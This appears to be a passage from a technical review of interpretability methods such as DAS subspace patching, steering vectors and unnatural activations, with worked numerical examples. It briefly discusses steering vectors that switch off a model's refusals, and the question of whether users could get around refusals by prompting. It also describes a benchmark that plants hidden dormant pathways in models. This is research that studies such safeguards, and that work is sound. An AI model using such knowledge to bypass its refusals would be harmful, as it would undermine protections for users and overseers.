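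This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023. If an edit can connect previously unused variation to the output, it can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Its success therefore isn't evidence that the fact was there, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model. Makelov and colleagues compared the two interventions only on the edited answer and the overall disturbance to the layer's output. They didn't test whether related facts changed as they should.

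### How common such directions should be

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in many layers. Suppose one component writes a feature into the residual stream along a direction v, a later component reads it there, and an MLP between them plays no part. They argue that the MLP's hidden neurons will nevertheless contain a direction that appears to carry the feature. Their argument has two parts:

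1. Some change in the hidden activation makes the MLP write along v. The down-projection of GPT-2 Small has full rank, which means that it can produce any vector in the residual stream, including v.
2. Some direction in its null space varies with the feature. The feature is present in the MLP's input, and the first matrix and the nonlinear function mostly preserve it.

If the MLP doesn't take part in the task, the change in the first step should hardly occur naturally. That change is then the dormant half of the mixture, and the null-space direction is the disconnected half.

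The second step has to be tested empirically, because a nonlinear function could destroy the feature. Makelov and colleagues did this by adding or subtracting a random direction in the stream and training a classifier to recover the sign from the hidden neurons. The classifier was right 99.6 percent of the time when the added vector was a tenth as long as the stream vector, and 83 percent of the time when it was a thousandth as long. A separate analysis suggested that the null-space part of the hidden activation preserves much of the geometry of the MLP's input, except in the first layer.

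The replication contains a small hint in favour of this argument. In the MLPs, Wu and colleagues found accuracies of 2, 4 and 2 percent in layers 7, 8 and 9, and zero in all the others. These layers are around where the S-inhibition heads pass their output to the name movers. If the nonzero accuracies came from chance or overfitting, there would be no reason for them to cluster there.

Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common but don't regard them as illusions. If the effect were robust, they would consider it interesting evidence of latent causal structure. For example, the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name order but normally cancel each other's contributions. Patching the whole state would change both subspaces and have little effect, while patching a subspace would change only one.

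Makelov and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Researchers have found whole attention heads that work against each other, and a whole-state patch can't rule out cancellation inside one layer. They still think it unlikely, partly because circuits for particular tasks usually involve few components. Their argument implies that every MLP along the way has a suitable direction, and it would be surprising if all of those layers were involved without being detected.

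The random-weight experiment makes the cancellation account even less convincing as a description of what the model learned. We can always describe a random layer as containing two cancelling subspaces, as we could with the three-unit network. That description is mathematically correct whether or not training gave the layer any role. A successful patch therefore shows that the layer could carry the signal, but we need further evidence to conclude that it does.

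### The two versions of the paper

The dispute began with a blog post in 2023, followed late that year by the long version of the paper. Wu and colleagues published their reply on 23 January 2024. A shorter version of the paper then appeared at the ICLR 2024 conference, with Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, as an additional author. The acknowledgements in the long version already included thanks to him for help with the writing and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative".

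Both versions report the same main results and call the effect an illusion. The conference version by Makelov and colleagues is more cautious about the effect's scope. It presents the problem as one of naive approaches to subspace interventions and calls the argument about prevalence informal. It also suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, which is closer to the complaint in the reply about single pairs of facts. But it omits the appendix on overfitting, the 100-dimensional experiment, the approximation of ROME and the discussion of cancelling subspaces. It refers readers to the long version for the full account and doesn't cite the reply.

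The conference version also states its hypothesis more precisely. It proposes that for some trained models, tasks and MLP directions, a patch has a strong effect that shrinks considerably once the null-space part is gone. The figures of 46.7 and 13.5 percent support this modest claim, if we accept 46.7 percent as strong. The claim doesn't require most DAS results to be illusory. (Readers of this version should ignore the table's caption, which describes 100 percent as no change. The text defines the measure as above, with 0 percent as no change.)

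### Later uses of the argument

Some later work treats the illusion as a risk that any subspace intervention has to address. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, then patches them. It defends these patches on the grounds that the method doesn't search for large effects, that it works in the residual stream, and that values from nearly independent subspaces can combine more or less freely.

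The last reason is close to the product condition. If two parts of an activation are nearly independent, random swaps will seldom create an impossible combination, though they still can. In the three-unit network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 and h₃ would fail this criterion because x can be determined from either the component along the direction or the rest of the activation alone. Only (1, 0, 1)/√2, whose patches always give natural activations, would pass.

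*Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) removes subspaces instead of copying them from another input, and checks for a dormant pathway. The subspace of interest was the least dormant of those examined. Removing it destroyed the models' recall of facts, while removing a random subspace of the same size did not.

These checks make a purely dormant subspace unlikely, but they don't exclude one that mixes dormant and disconnected directions. In the three-unit network, the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 varies with every input, so the direction isn't dormant. Removing that component turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls from x to 0. As with the patch, the variation comes from the disconnected neuron, but it affects the output through the dormant one.

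## How training selects directions that outdo the whole state

In GPT-2 Small, patching the learned residual direction had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz find the same pattern in most of the models and tasks they examined. They attribute most of it to the loss that trains the direction.

### The effect of a part and of the whole

They measure the output by z, the network's logit for the token that should follow the source minus its logit for the token that should follow the base. Three quantities describe how z changes from its value in the base run:

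- T, the total effect, is the change when the source replaces the whole input.
- G is the change after a whole-state patch at one site.
- e(d) is the change after a patch along a single direction d, a vector of length one, at the same site.

The excess is the amount by which e(d) is larger than G. G is a useful reference because a whole-state patch involves no training. At the readout (the last layer's output at the last token), G equals T because the network computes its answer from that vector alone.

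A short derivation shows how e(d) can exceed G. Let Δ again be h_s − h_b, and let w be the gradient of z, the vector that gives the change in z per unit of movement along each coordinate. For small changes, adding a vector v to the state changes z by about w · v. The patch along d adds (d · Δ)d and the whole-state patch adds Δ, so to first order

e(d) = (d · w)(d · Δ)

G = w · Δ

The factor d · w is how strongly the output responds to movement along d, and d · Δ is how far the change of input moves the state along d. Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ. We can compute w · Δ by multiplying the components of w and Δ along each of them and adding the products, so

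e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) = G

Patching one direction therefore has a larger effect than patching the whole state exactly when the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number. In the three-unit network, patching h₁, h₂ and h₃ separately produces 0, 0 and 1 times the intended change. Patching along the rotated axes that Wu and colleagues used produces 1, −1 and 1 times that change. Both sets of effects add up to 1, the effect of patching the whole state.

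### The best direction

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate the excess with a two-dimensional example in which Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0). Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.207.

That patch moves the state by (0.854, 0.354). The first coordinate falls 0.146 short of its source value, while the second increases by 0.354 even though it is the same for both inputs. Patching the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207 because it moves the second coordinate the other way.

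If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole-state patch does nothing, because the output doesn't depend on the only coordinate that changes. Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ still has an effect of 0.5. That direction mixes a disconnected direction, Δ, with a dormant one, w, as in the illusion of Makelov and colleagues. The illusion and the excess thus come from the same geometry, with different angles between w and Δ.

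For a single pair of inputs, the best direction always bisects the angle θ between w and Δ. Its effect is ½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), and if G is positive, dividing by G gives

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. It equals 1 only when w and Δ point the same way.

In the three-unit network, w is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (x′ − x)(1, 0, 1), so the angle between them is about 72 degrees. The formula is exact here because the network is linear. The best direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), and patching along it moves the output by (1 + √10)/2 ≈ 2.08 times the intended change. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along this direction gives the activation (3.00, 2.53, 4.26) and an output of 9.32, whereas the network's normal output for input 5 is 5.

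Anyone who looked only for the largest effect would prefer this direction to the three we compared earlier. But the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as the whole-state patch, so comparing effect sizes wouldn't single it out. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the patched direction is the variable's.

DAS has to find one direction that works for many pairs. Let M be the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The mean effect of a unit direction d is dᵀMd, which is at most M's largest eigenvalue. The mean of G is the sum of all M's eigenvalues. The best direction may differ between pairs. If w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another, G is 1 for each pair, but every direction has a mean effect of ½.

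### Changing only the loss

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the counterfactual label. In these experiments, that label is the token that should follow the source. The loss reaches zero only when the network assigns the label a probability of 1, so a direction that pushes z beyond its value on the source can still lower the loss. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this kind of objective effect-seeking.

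A target-aimed objective is minimized at a specified effect, so overshooting that effect raises the loss. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) trains a DAS direction for birth years with such an objective. The loss is the squared difference between Llama-2-7B's expected decade after the patch and the source's decade. Other methods choose a direction without running the intervention, for example by subtracting one class's average activation from another's.

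Bao and colleagues (2026), whose method Tanyel and Ayvaz include in their comparison, argue that maximising a label's probability makes interventions prone to overfitting. Their variant, CDAS, makes the same patch as DAS but compares the patched network's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those of the source run. It minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

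To isolate the effect of the loss, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout of fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 90 tasks include grammatical agreement, the sentiment of film reviews, facts about cities and indirect object identification. They started from the same three random points for each of four objectives: cross-entropy, the squared difference from each pair's T, the CDAS divergence, and the mean effect itself. They excluded combinations of model and task with too few test sentences or no clear total effect, which left 1,168.

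With cross-entropy, the median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. With squared error, it was typically within 3 percent of T, and with CDAS, each model's median was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T. Ten times as much training barely changed the cross-entropy results.

At least one direction clearly exceeded T in 1,124 of the cases, and cross-entropy DAS did so in 1,096 of these. Nearly all the exceptions were sentences in which the base should continue with "ever", which the models gave a probability of about half a percent. Lowering the score of such an unlikely word raises z but hardly changes the cross-entropy, so training on cross-entropy does little to lower that score. The exceptions follow from the formula for the loss, so they support the explanation.

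The angle between w and Δ also predicts how much room there is for an excess. In tasks with only two possible answers, its median was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times T. The predictions were typically within 2 to 6 percent of the largest effect found by direct search. (This excludes Gemma-2, which passes its final logits through a function that limits their size. There the largest effect exceeded the first-order maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, and in none after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed that function.)

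Testing a learned direction on new examples, as Wu and colleagues recommended, doesn't remove the excess. On new templates for indirect object identification with two names, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases. New examples show what is specific to the training inputs, but an angle between w and Δ that all inputs share is the same in both sets. However, the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction from the training sentences.

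The change of noun in some agreement tasks doesn't explain the excess. In these tasks, the source has a different noun as well as a different number ("senators" and "minister"), so the whole-state patch might also copy a second feature that works against the intended one. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs in which only the number changes, and cross-entropy DAS still had model medians of 1.20 to 2.14 times T, about the same as before.

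In indirect object identification with twenty names, by contrast, no single direction exceeded T in any model, and cross-entropy DAS reached only about a fifth of T. Different names need different directions, as in the example with two conflicting pairs. With a 16-dimensional subspace, the effect rose to between 1.13 and 1.60 times T, so larger subspaces can exceed T even when no single direction does.

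### Sites where the whole-state patch does almost nothing

Researchers have to measure G because a site inside the network usually produces only part of the total effect. G can even exceed T, as it did for the adjective and verb in Pythia-410m, so the right comparison is with G rather than T.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions in six smaller models, at individual sentence parts and layers. Changing the input affected 18,221 of these sites, and cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of them.

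G can understate the role of a site that matters only together with another one. G* is therefore the larger of G and what the site adds when it is patched together with another part of the sentence at the same layer. The table shows five sites in Qwen2.5-0.5B, four from a review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished" and one from a sentence about vaccination. Effects are given as multiples of T.

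| Site | Learned direction | Whole state (G*) | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 (vaccination) | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

At 4,300 sites across the six models, the learned direction had a significant effect but G* was not significantly above zero. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T. They matter mainly to someone who takes any effect of a learned direction as a sign that the network uses the site.

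Freezing attention means giving every later head the attention weights it had in the base run, so the patch can't change which tokens the head attends to. Across all sites, this removed 58 percent of the excess but only 10 percent of the effect of whole-state patches. The learned directions thus often work by making later heads attend to a token they would otherwise mostly ignore.

An attention head computes a score for each token and gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Let a be the gradient of one head's score with respect to the state at the site. If a is perpendicular to Δ, copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged to first order, but copying only the component along the direction halfway between a and Δ raises it by ½‖a‖‖Δ‖.

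This calculation covers only the first layer that reads the patched state, and attention often rises most in a later layer. It predicts where attention matters no better than simpler measures do, such as the length of Δ. The first-order maximum is also not an upper bound inside the network, since cross-entropy DAS exceeded it at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention.

Training toward a target doesn't help if the target is too large for the site. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used T as the target for squared error, the learned effect exceeded G by a median of 0.09 T, nearly as much as with cross-entropy (0.11 T). CDAS has the same problem because its target is the output of the complete source run. It produced significant effects at 3,720 sites where the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect.

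When G was the target of the squared-error loss instead, the results stayed close to G. This shows that the loss controls the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that the direction is right, because many directions can have the same effect, as in the three-unit network.

Directions computed without training give clearer evidence of where the excess comes from. On tasks other than indirect object identification, patching along the average difference between classes produced 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patches, and patching along the average gradient produced 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two produced 2.11 times. The excess is therefore a property of certain directions, and training matters because some losses select them.

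### Published scores and a reporting check

The excess affects rankings of interpretability methods. CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts introduced in 2024, compares seven methods on 29 linguistic tasks by the size of their effects. DAS ranked first, with a median score two to three times that of the whole-state patch.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source, which matters in the 19 tasks where the two sentences can differ in length. They corrected the error and reran these tasks on five models. The difference between class averages then scored about 0.97 times as much as the whole state, up from between 0.58 and 0.78 times. DAS still scored between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much as the whole state. The error had made some of the other methods look worse than they were, but it doesn't explain DAS's lead.

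They also rebuilt the benchmark's maps of where each effect occurs. In one task, whether a sentence starts with "No" or "The" determines whether "any" or "some" should appear later. CausalGym's account of how this information moves from the first word to later ones in Pythia-1b agrees with the whole-state patches. But DAS still finds effects of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where the whole-state patch gives at most 0.06 T.

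Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that one sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b achieved 109.8 percent of the total effect. Rerunning the code gave 114.7 percent, but with an uncertainty range of 85 to 137 percent, so this direction may not have a larger effect than the whole state.

Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the excess, because it records only whether the right label wins. At the readout, cross-entropy DAS and the whole-state patch both got every test pair right in 317 of the 1,103 cases where the effect of DAS exceeded T. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose reporting more than a score for each learned direction:

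1. Measure G* at the same site, with its uncertainty.
2. Report the learned effect divided by G*. If the ratio is clearly above 1, don't count the excess as stronger evidence that the site carries the variable.
3. If G* isn't clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and works for directions found by any method.

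G* includes at most one other part of the sentence, and only the last token of each part, so it can miss effects that depend on more parts or tokens together. It also measures only a site's net effect, so it can't rule out the cancelling representations that Wu and colleagues suggested.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee a natural activation either, as the patch along h₃ in the three-unit network showed.

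### Alignment maps without restrictions

DAS allows only rotations, but the general definition of causal abstraction would permit any invertible map from activations to new coordinates. A patch would then convert the base and source activations to these coordinates, swap some of them, and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some map of this kind aligns any algorithm perfectly with any network, provided that:

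- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of tokens are
- different inputs always produce different activations
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network solves the task.

The proof uses a map under which each new coordinate alone identifies the activation that the network produced before the swap. Such a map exists because there are only countably many of these activations, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. Each coordinate therefore determines the value of every variable, so any coordinate can stand for any variable.

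In the addition example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. Swapping the coordinate chosen for the carry gives a combination that belongs to neither input. The map is not yet defined for this combination, so we can send it to any unused activation that makes the network answer 32. In the proof, we do the same for every other combination.

The construction therefore depends on leaving the set of natural activations. It maps each new combination to an activation chosen to give the desired answer, one that the network doesn't produce before the swap. The map works as a lookup table, so its success is not evidence of how the network adds.

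The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. To see what training finds in practice, they used reversible neural networks as maps for indirect object identification in Pythia models. With an eight-layer map, interchange accuracy was close to perfect throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, even when its weights were random, although the model begins to learn the task only around step 3,000. With rotations, accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

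The nonlinear maps failed when the test used names that had not appeared in training. In another task, a network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first vector stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear ones were too small. So limits on the map and new test inputs can exclude alignments that the theorem allows.

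Restricting maps to rotations prevents this kind of lookup table, but the excess can still occur. Sutter and colleagues found that interchange accuracy with rotations was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz interpret this as the same excess, measured by accuracy.

DAS starts from the desired agreement and searches for a map that produces it, so agreement on the training pairs can't also serve as an independent test of the map. A programmer instead states the abstraction function and the invariant first, then proves the obligations. Programmers do revise an invariant when a proof fails, but then they have to prove all the obligations again.

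The programmer must also make the two routes give equal results. If the specification requires 5, an output of 9.32 is an error, even if it is a strong effect in the right direction.

An unrestricted map would let even the array set pass a meaningless test. Suppose someone claims that copying the count 2 into ([4, 4], 1) should produce the set {4, 9}. We could invent a coding of the stored states so that, for this pair of objects, swapping the part labelled "count" always gives ([4, 9], 2). Every later call would then match the claim, but the 9 would have come from our coding, not from either object.

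## When an unnatural activation undermines a conclusion and when it does not

A programmer can reject every invalid state because correct code never produces one. In interchange interventions, however, nearly every partial swap gives a vector that no input produces exactly, so a researcher who rejected every unnatural activation would have almost no interventions left. Grant and colleagues therefore divide departures from the natural set into harmless ones, which don't affect the conclusion the researcher wants to draw, and pernicious ones, which can make a false conclusion look true, typically by activating a hidden pathway.

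### Changes that later layers ignore

The clearest harmless departures lie in the behavioural null space. Let ψ be the computation from the patched site to some later point, and let X be a set of natural activations. A vector v is in the behavioural null space of ψ if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

If ψ is multiplication by a matrix, these vectors are the matrix's null space. If ψ is nonlinear, the size of the edit matters as well as its direction. Suppose a unit replaces negative numbers with zero, and its input is −2 on every natural activation. An edit that raises this input by 1 leaves the output at zero, but an edit three times as long in the same direction raises the output to 1.

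Where ψ ends also matters. In the slides for their talk, Grant and colleagues use a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), which maps (1, 1) to zero. Adding (1, 1) to the activation (3, 1) gives (4, 2), and the matrix maps both activations to (2, 4). The change can't affect a claim about this output. But each entry of the output is a sum of products, and the activation's first coordinate now contributes 4 to the first sum instead of 3, so a claim about the separate contributions could be wrong.

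An unnatural activation is also harmless when the swapped variable affects the output only through its sign. Suppose variable b is 2 whenever variable a is 1, and 6 whenever a is 3. Copying b from the first kind of input into the second gives a = 3 and b = 2, which no input produces. The output stays the same because both values of b are positive, so we can correctly conclude that the difference between 2 and 6 doesn't matter. Grant and colleagues include the sign rule in their definition, which covers every value in the variable's subspace, natural or not. We therefore need to know how the network behaves outside the natural set before we can call this departure harmless.

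Researchers probably can't list every harmless departure from the activation manifold, because whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Even an edit inside the behavioural null space can matter, for example when a researcher is using it to check that the network ignores that direction.

### A circuit with a silent unit

Their main example of a pernicious departure is a circuit that takes an activation h with four coordinates and computes three hidden units. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

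u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Class A has two natural states, A1 and A2, and class B has two, B1 and B2. The intervention adds the difference between the class means, which is a common choice of steering vector. The mean of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference δ is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

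| State | h | (u₁, u₂, u₃) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Mean of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Adding δ moves both class-B states into class A. B1 moves only through u₃, which is zero on all four natural states. B2 moves through u₁, which A1 also uses, and its three hidden units end up with exactly the values they have for A1.

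Neither the output nor the distance from the natural states reveals this difference. B1 + δ has the higher score, although it relies on a hidden pathway. Both patched states are 0.87 from the nearest natural state.

B2 + δ is also suspect. The input to u₁ is 0.75 before u₁ subtracts its threshold of 0.5, and 0.25 of that input comes from h₄, which is zero in both class-A states. That part is therefore left over from class B, and without it u₁ would stay at zero. The result supports the claim that u₁ can produce the answer "A", but not the claim that δ gives u₁ the same input that class-A states do.

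### The average of two valid states

Grant and colleagues check their diagnosis by moving the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A. The convex hull is the smallest convex set containing the natural class-A states, here the line segment between A1 and A2. After this correction, u₃ is zero and the circuit no longer outputs "A". They take this to confirm that the departure, rather than a natural mechanism, caused the original effect.

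However, the nearest point is the mean of A1 and A2, and the last row of the table shows that this has a score of 0. The circuit doesn't assign the average of two class-A states to class A. B2 + δ has the same nearest point, so the correction also removes the effect that worked through u₁. The loss of an effect under this correction therefore doesn't show that a hidden pathway caused it. Nor is the convex hull a safe stand-in for the valid states. (This is a new reading of the example's numbers, and Grant and colleagues don't draw it.)

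In this circuit the failure occurs at only one point, because every other point on the segment has a positive score. But if we raise the thresholds of u₁ and u₂ from 0.5 to 0.6, all four natural states keep their classes, and the failure spreads to every point (t, 1 − t, 1, 0) with t from 0.4 to 0.7, where the score is 0. The hull would be too weak as an invariant, like the condition 0 ≤ n ≤ 2 for the array set.

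### Hidden pathways without silent units

Searching for silent units would miss some pernicious departures. In the earlier example with output weights 1, −1, ½ and ½, the first two coordinates form what Grant and colleagues call balanced subspaces, because their contributions cancel on every natural input. Copying only the second coordinate from the source stopped them from cancelling and produced the source's output.

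This would count as a success for the second coordinate in an interchange test, although only the last two coordinates determine the output on natural inputs. Yet the second coordinate is always active, and the copied value is natural. Copying the first two coordinates together leaves the output unchanged, which would reveal the cancellation if someone thought to test that pair.

Other departures stay invisible until the context changes. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a second layer to the ReLU circuit, with one score for each of three answers. The number c comes from the context, such as another part of the input:

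- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

The highest score wins, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. For B1 + δ, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and c − 0.5. The network gives the intended answer, "A", until c exceeds 0.75, and then switches to "C". On natural states u₃ is zero, so "C" can't win unless c exceeds 1.25. With c = 1, the patched network therefore answers "C", which it would not do for any of the four natural states.

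This is a dormant behavioural change, meaning that the edit makes no difference in the contexts the researcher tested but does in others. B2 + δ doesn't have this problem here because its hidden units match A1's, so it gives the same answer as A1 for every c. Nobody can test a language model in every context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure outside the null space and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

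### Control and normal use

Whether these departures matter depends on what the researcher concludes from the intervention. The talk distinguishes finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. In the ReLU circuit, adding δ to B1 does produce the answer "A". Someone who only wants to control the output can accept that result, provided it holds in the contexts where they will use it. But it would be wrong to conclude from the same experiment that the circuit normally recognises class A through u₃, because it never does.

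*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for experiments on refusal. If editing an activation makes a model refuse a request, the researcher may conclude that editing it changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't establish that the edited part is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get around refusals.

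Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to names the model doesn't know. Steering with this feature made the model decline to answer 79 percent of questions about unknown names, up from 33 percent. When they set the feature's value only at the name's last token, a value near the top of its natural range raised the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A value beyond the natural range they observed raised it by 12 points. So the feature can control the behaviour, but the experiment gives little reason to think that its natural values do.

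Che and Li replace the single question of whether an intervention works with three tests:

- Installation copies the feature's value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that doesn't, and measures how much of the natural difference in behaviour appears.
- Removal makes the opposite swap, and measures how much of the difference disappears.
- Rescue disturbs an earlier part of the network, restores the feature's natural value further on, and measures how much of the disturbance it reverses.

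A high installation score shows that the feature's natural value is enough to produce the behaviour. Removal and rescue are evidence that the model uses the feature.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement features, Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Direction for unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% | 26% |
| Direction for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% | 9% |
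| Feature for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% | not run |

In Llama, copying the direction's value almost reproduces the behaviour, but removing it has little effect. A paper that reported only the installation score could easily describe this direction as the model's mechanism. The low removal score doesn't prove that the direction isn't the mechanism, since other parts of the network may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. Che and Li acknowledge that their tests rule out extreme values but not impossible combinations.

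Steering vectors can be far larger than any natural change. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied vectors that restore a task, such as translation into Spanish, after they had scrambled the examples in the prompt. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled down to natural size, they had almost no effect. Neither did copying in the activation from the unscrambled prompt at the same layer, so the steering can't have worked by recreating that activation. (Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering was strong, so the ratios needn't be typical.)

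The same paper contains an edit that supports a stronger conclusion even though it is probably unnatural. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state but left the written token unchanged. Natural runs presumably never combine one state's token with another state's representation.

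The tests covered cases where the original and edited states should lead to different next states. The model continued from the edited state in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after edits to random subspaces of the same size. When the next move was changed, the model's next state changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had only pushed the output towards one answer. The departure from natural activations therefore does little to weaken the claim that later steps compute from the edited value, because that claim predicted a different result for each move.

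An unnatural activation can undermine a conclusion about what users can make a model do. Safety researchers sometimes treat a vector that switches off refusals as a sign that users could get around them too. Mishra and colleagues object that users can only type prompts, and that almost surely no prompt produces the steered activation. This is a good reason not to infer that a model is vulnerable to prompts because it is vulnerable to steering. But a prompt might still lead to the same forbidden answer through a different activation, so their theorem doesn't show that the model is safe from its users.

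### Classifying departures in practice

Grant and colleagues give an algorithm for testing whether a patched activation's departure from natural activations is harmless, in the sense of lying inside the behavioural null space. The algorithm finds the part of the patched activation that lies outside a flat approximation to nearby natural activations of the intended class. It then adds this part to each of a set of natural activations and classifies the departure as harmful if any output changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

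In the ReLU circuit, the part outside is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for B1 + δ and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for B2 + δ. Adding these vectors to the four natural states changes the score by up to 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. With a small tolerance, the algorithm therefore classifies both departures as harmful. That is defensible, since both effects depend on an unnatural value of h₄, but it doesn't distinguish the one that uses a silent unit from the one that doesn't. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is approximate and can miss dormant changes, and that they have no principled way to classify departures for every claim.

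The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses a cruder rule. It flags patched activations that are far from the average natural one, then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise. Any flagged patch with a substantial effect therefore counts as pernicious, even if it works through the same units as natural inputs. A dormant change would count as harmless if the researcher hadn't tested the context that triggers it.

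In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made it possible to test such classifiers against known answers. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway was inactive on all their test prompts, so the models' answers didn't change, but an intervention could activate it. They could tell whether an intervention's success had depended on the pathways by switching them off and repeating the intervention. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

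The algorithm from Grant and colleagues did not reliably identify which successful interventions needed an added pathway. Its average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 across models, tasks and kinds of pathway, where guessing would score 0.5. Distances at the patched site did no better overall, and in some settings the interventions that used an added pathway were closer to the natural activations than those that did not.

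In their own test, Liu and Chen record the range of each MLP neuron downstream of the patch over natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the patched run with these neurons held within their ranges and measure how much of the chosen answer's lead disappears. We can do the same in the ReLU circuit. On natural class-A states, u₁ is at most 0.25, u₂ is at most 0.5 and u₃ is always 0. Enforcing these limits removes the entire score of B1 + δ and leaves the score of B2 + δ unchanged.

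This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the added pathways pushed individual neurons out of their natural ranges. The high scores are partly built in, because those pathways produce exactly the signal that the test measures. Liu and Chen therefore also spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural. In the three larger models the test then scored only 0.39 to 0.70. First moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B the result was still no better than guessing. (Separate checks of the array and the count fail on the array set for the same reason.)

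DAS also readily finds such pathways in the benchmark. When Liu and Chen trained it on the modified models for the pronoun task, pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range supplied more than half of the winning answer's lead in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. High interchange accuracy in these models is therefore almost no evidence of how they normally choose a pronoun.

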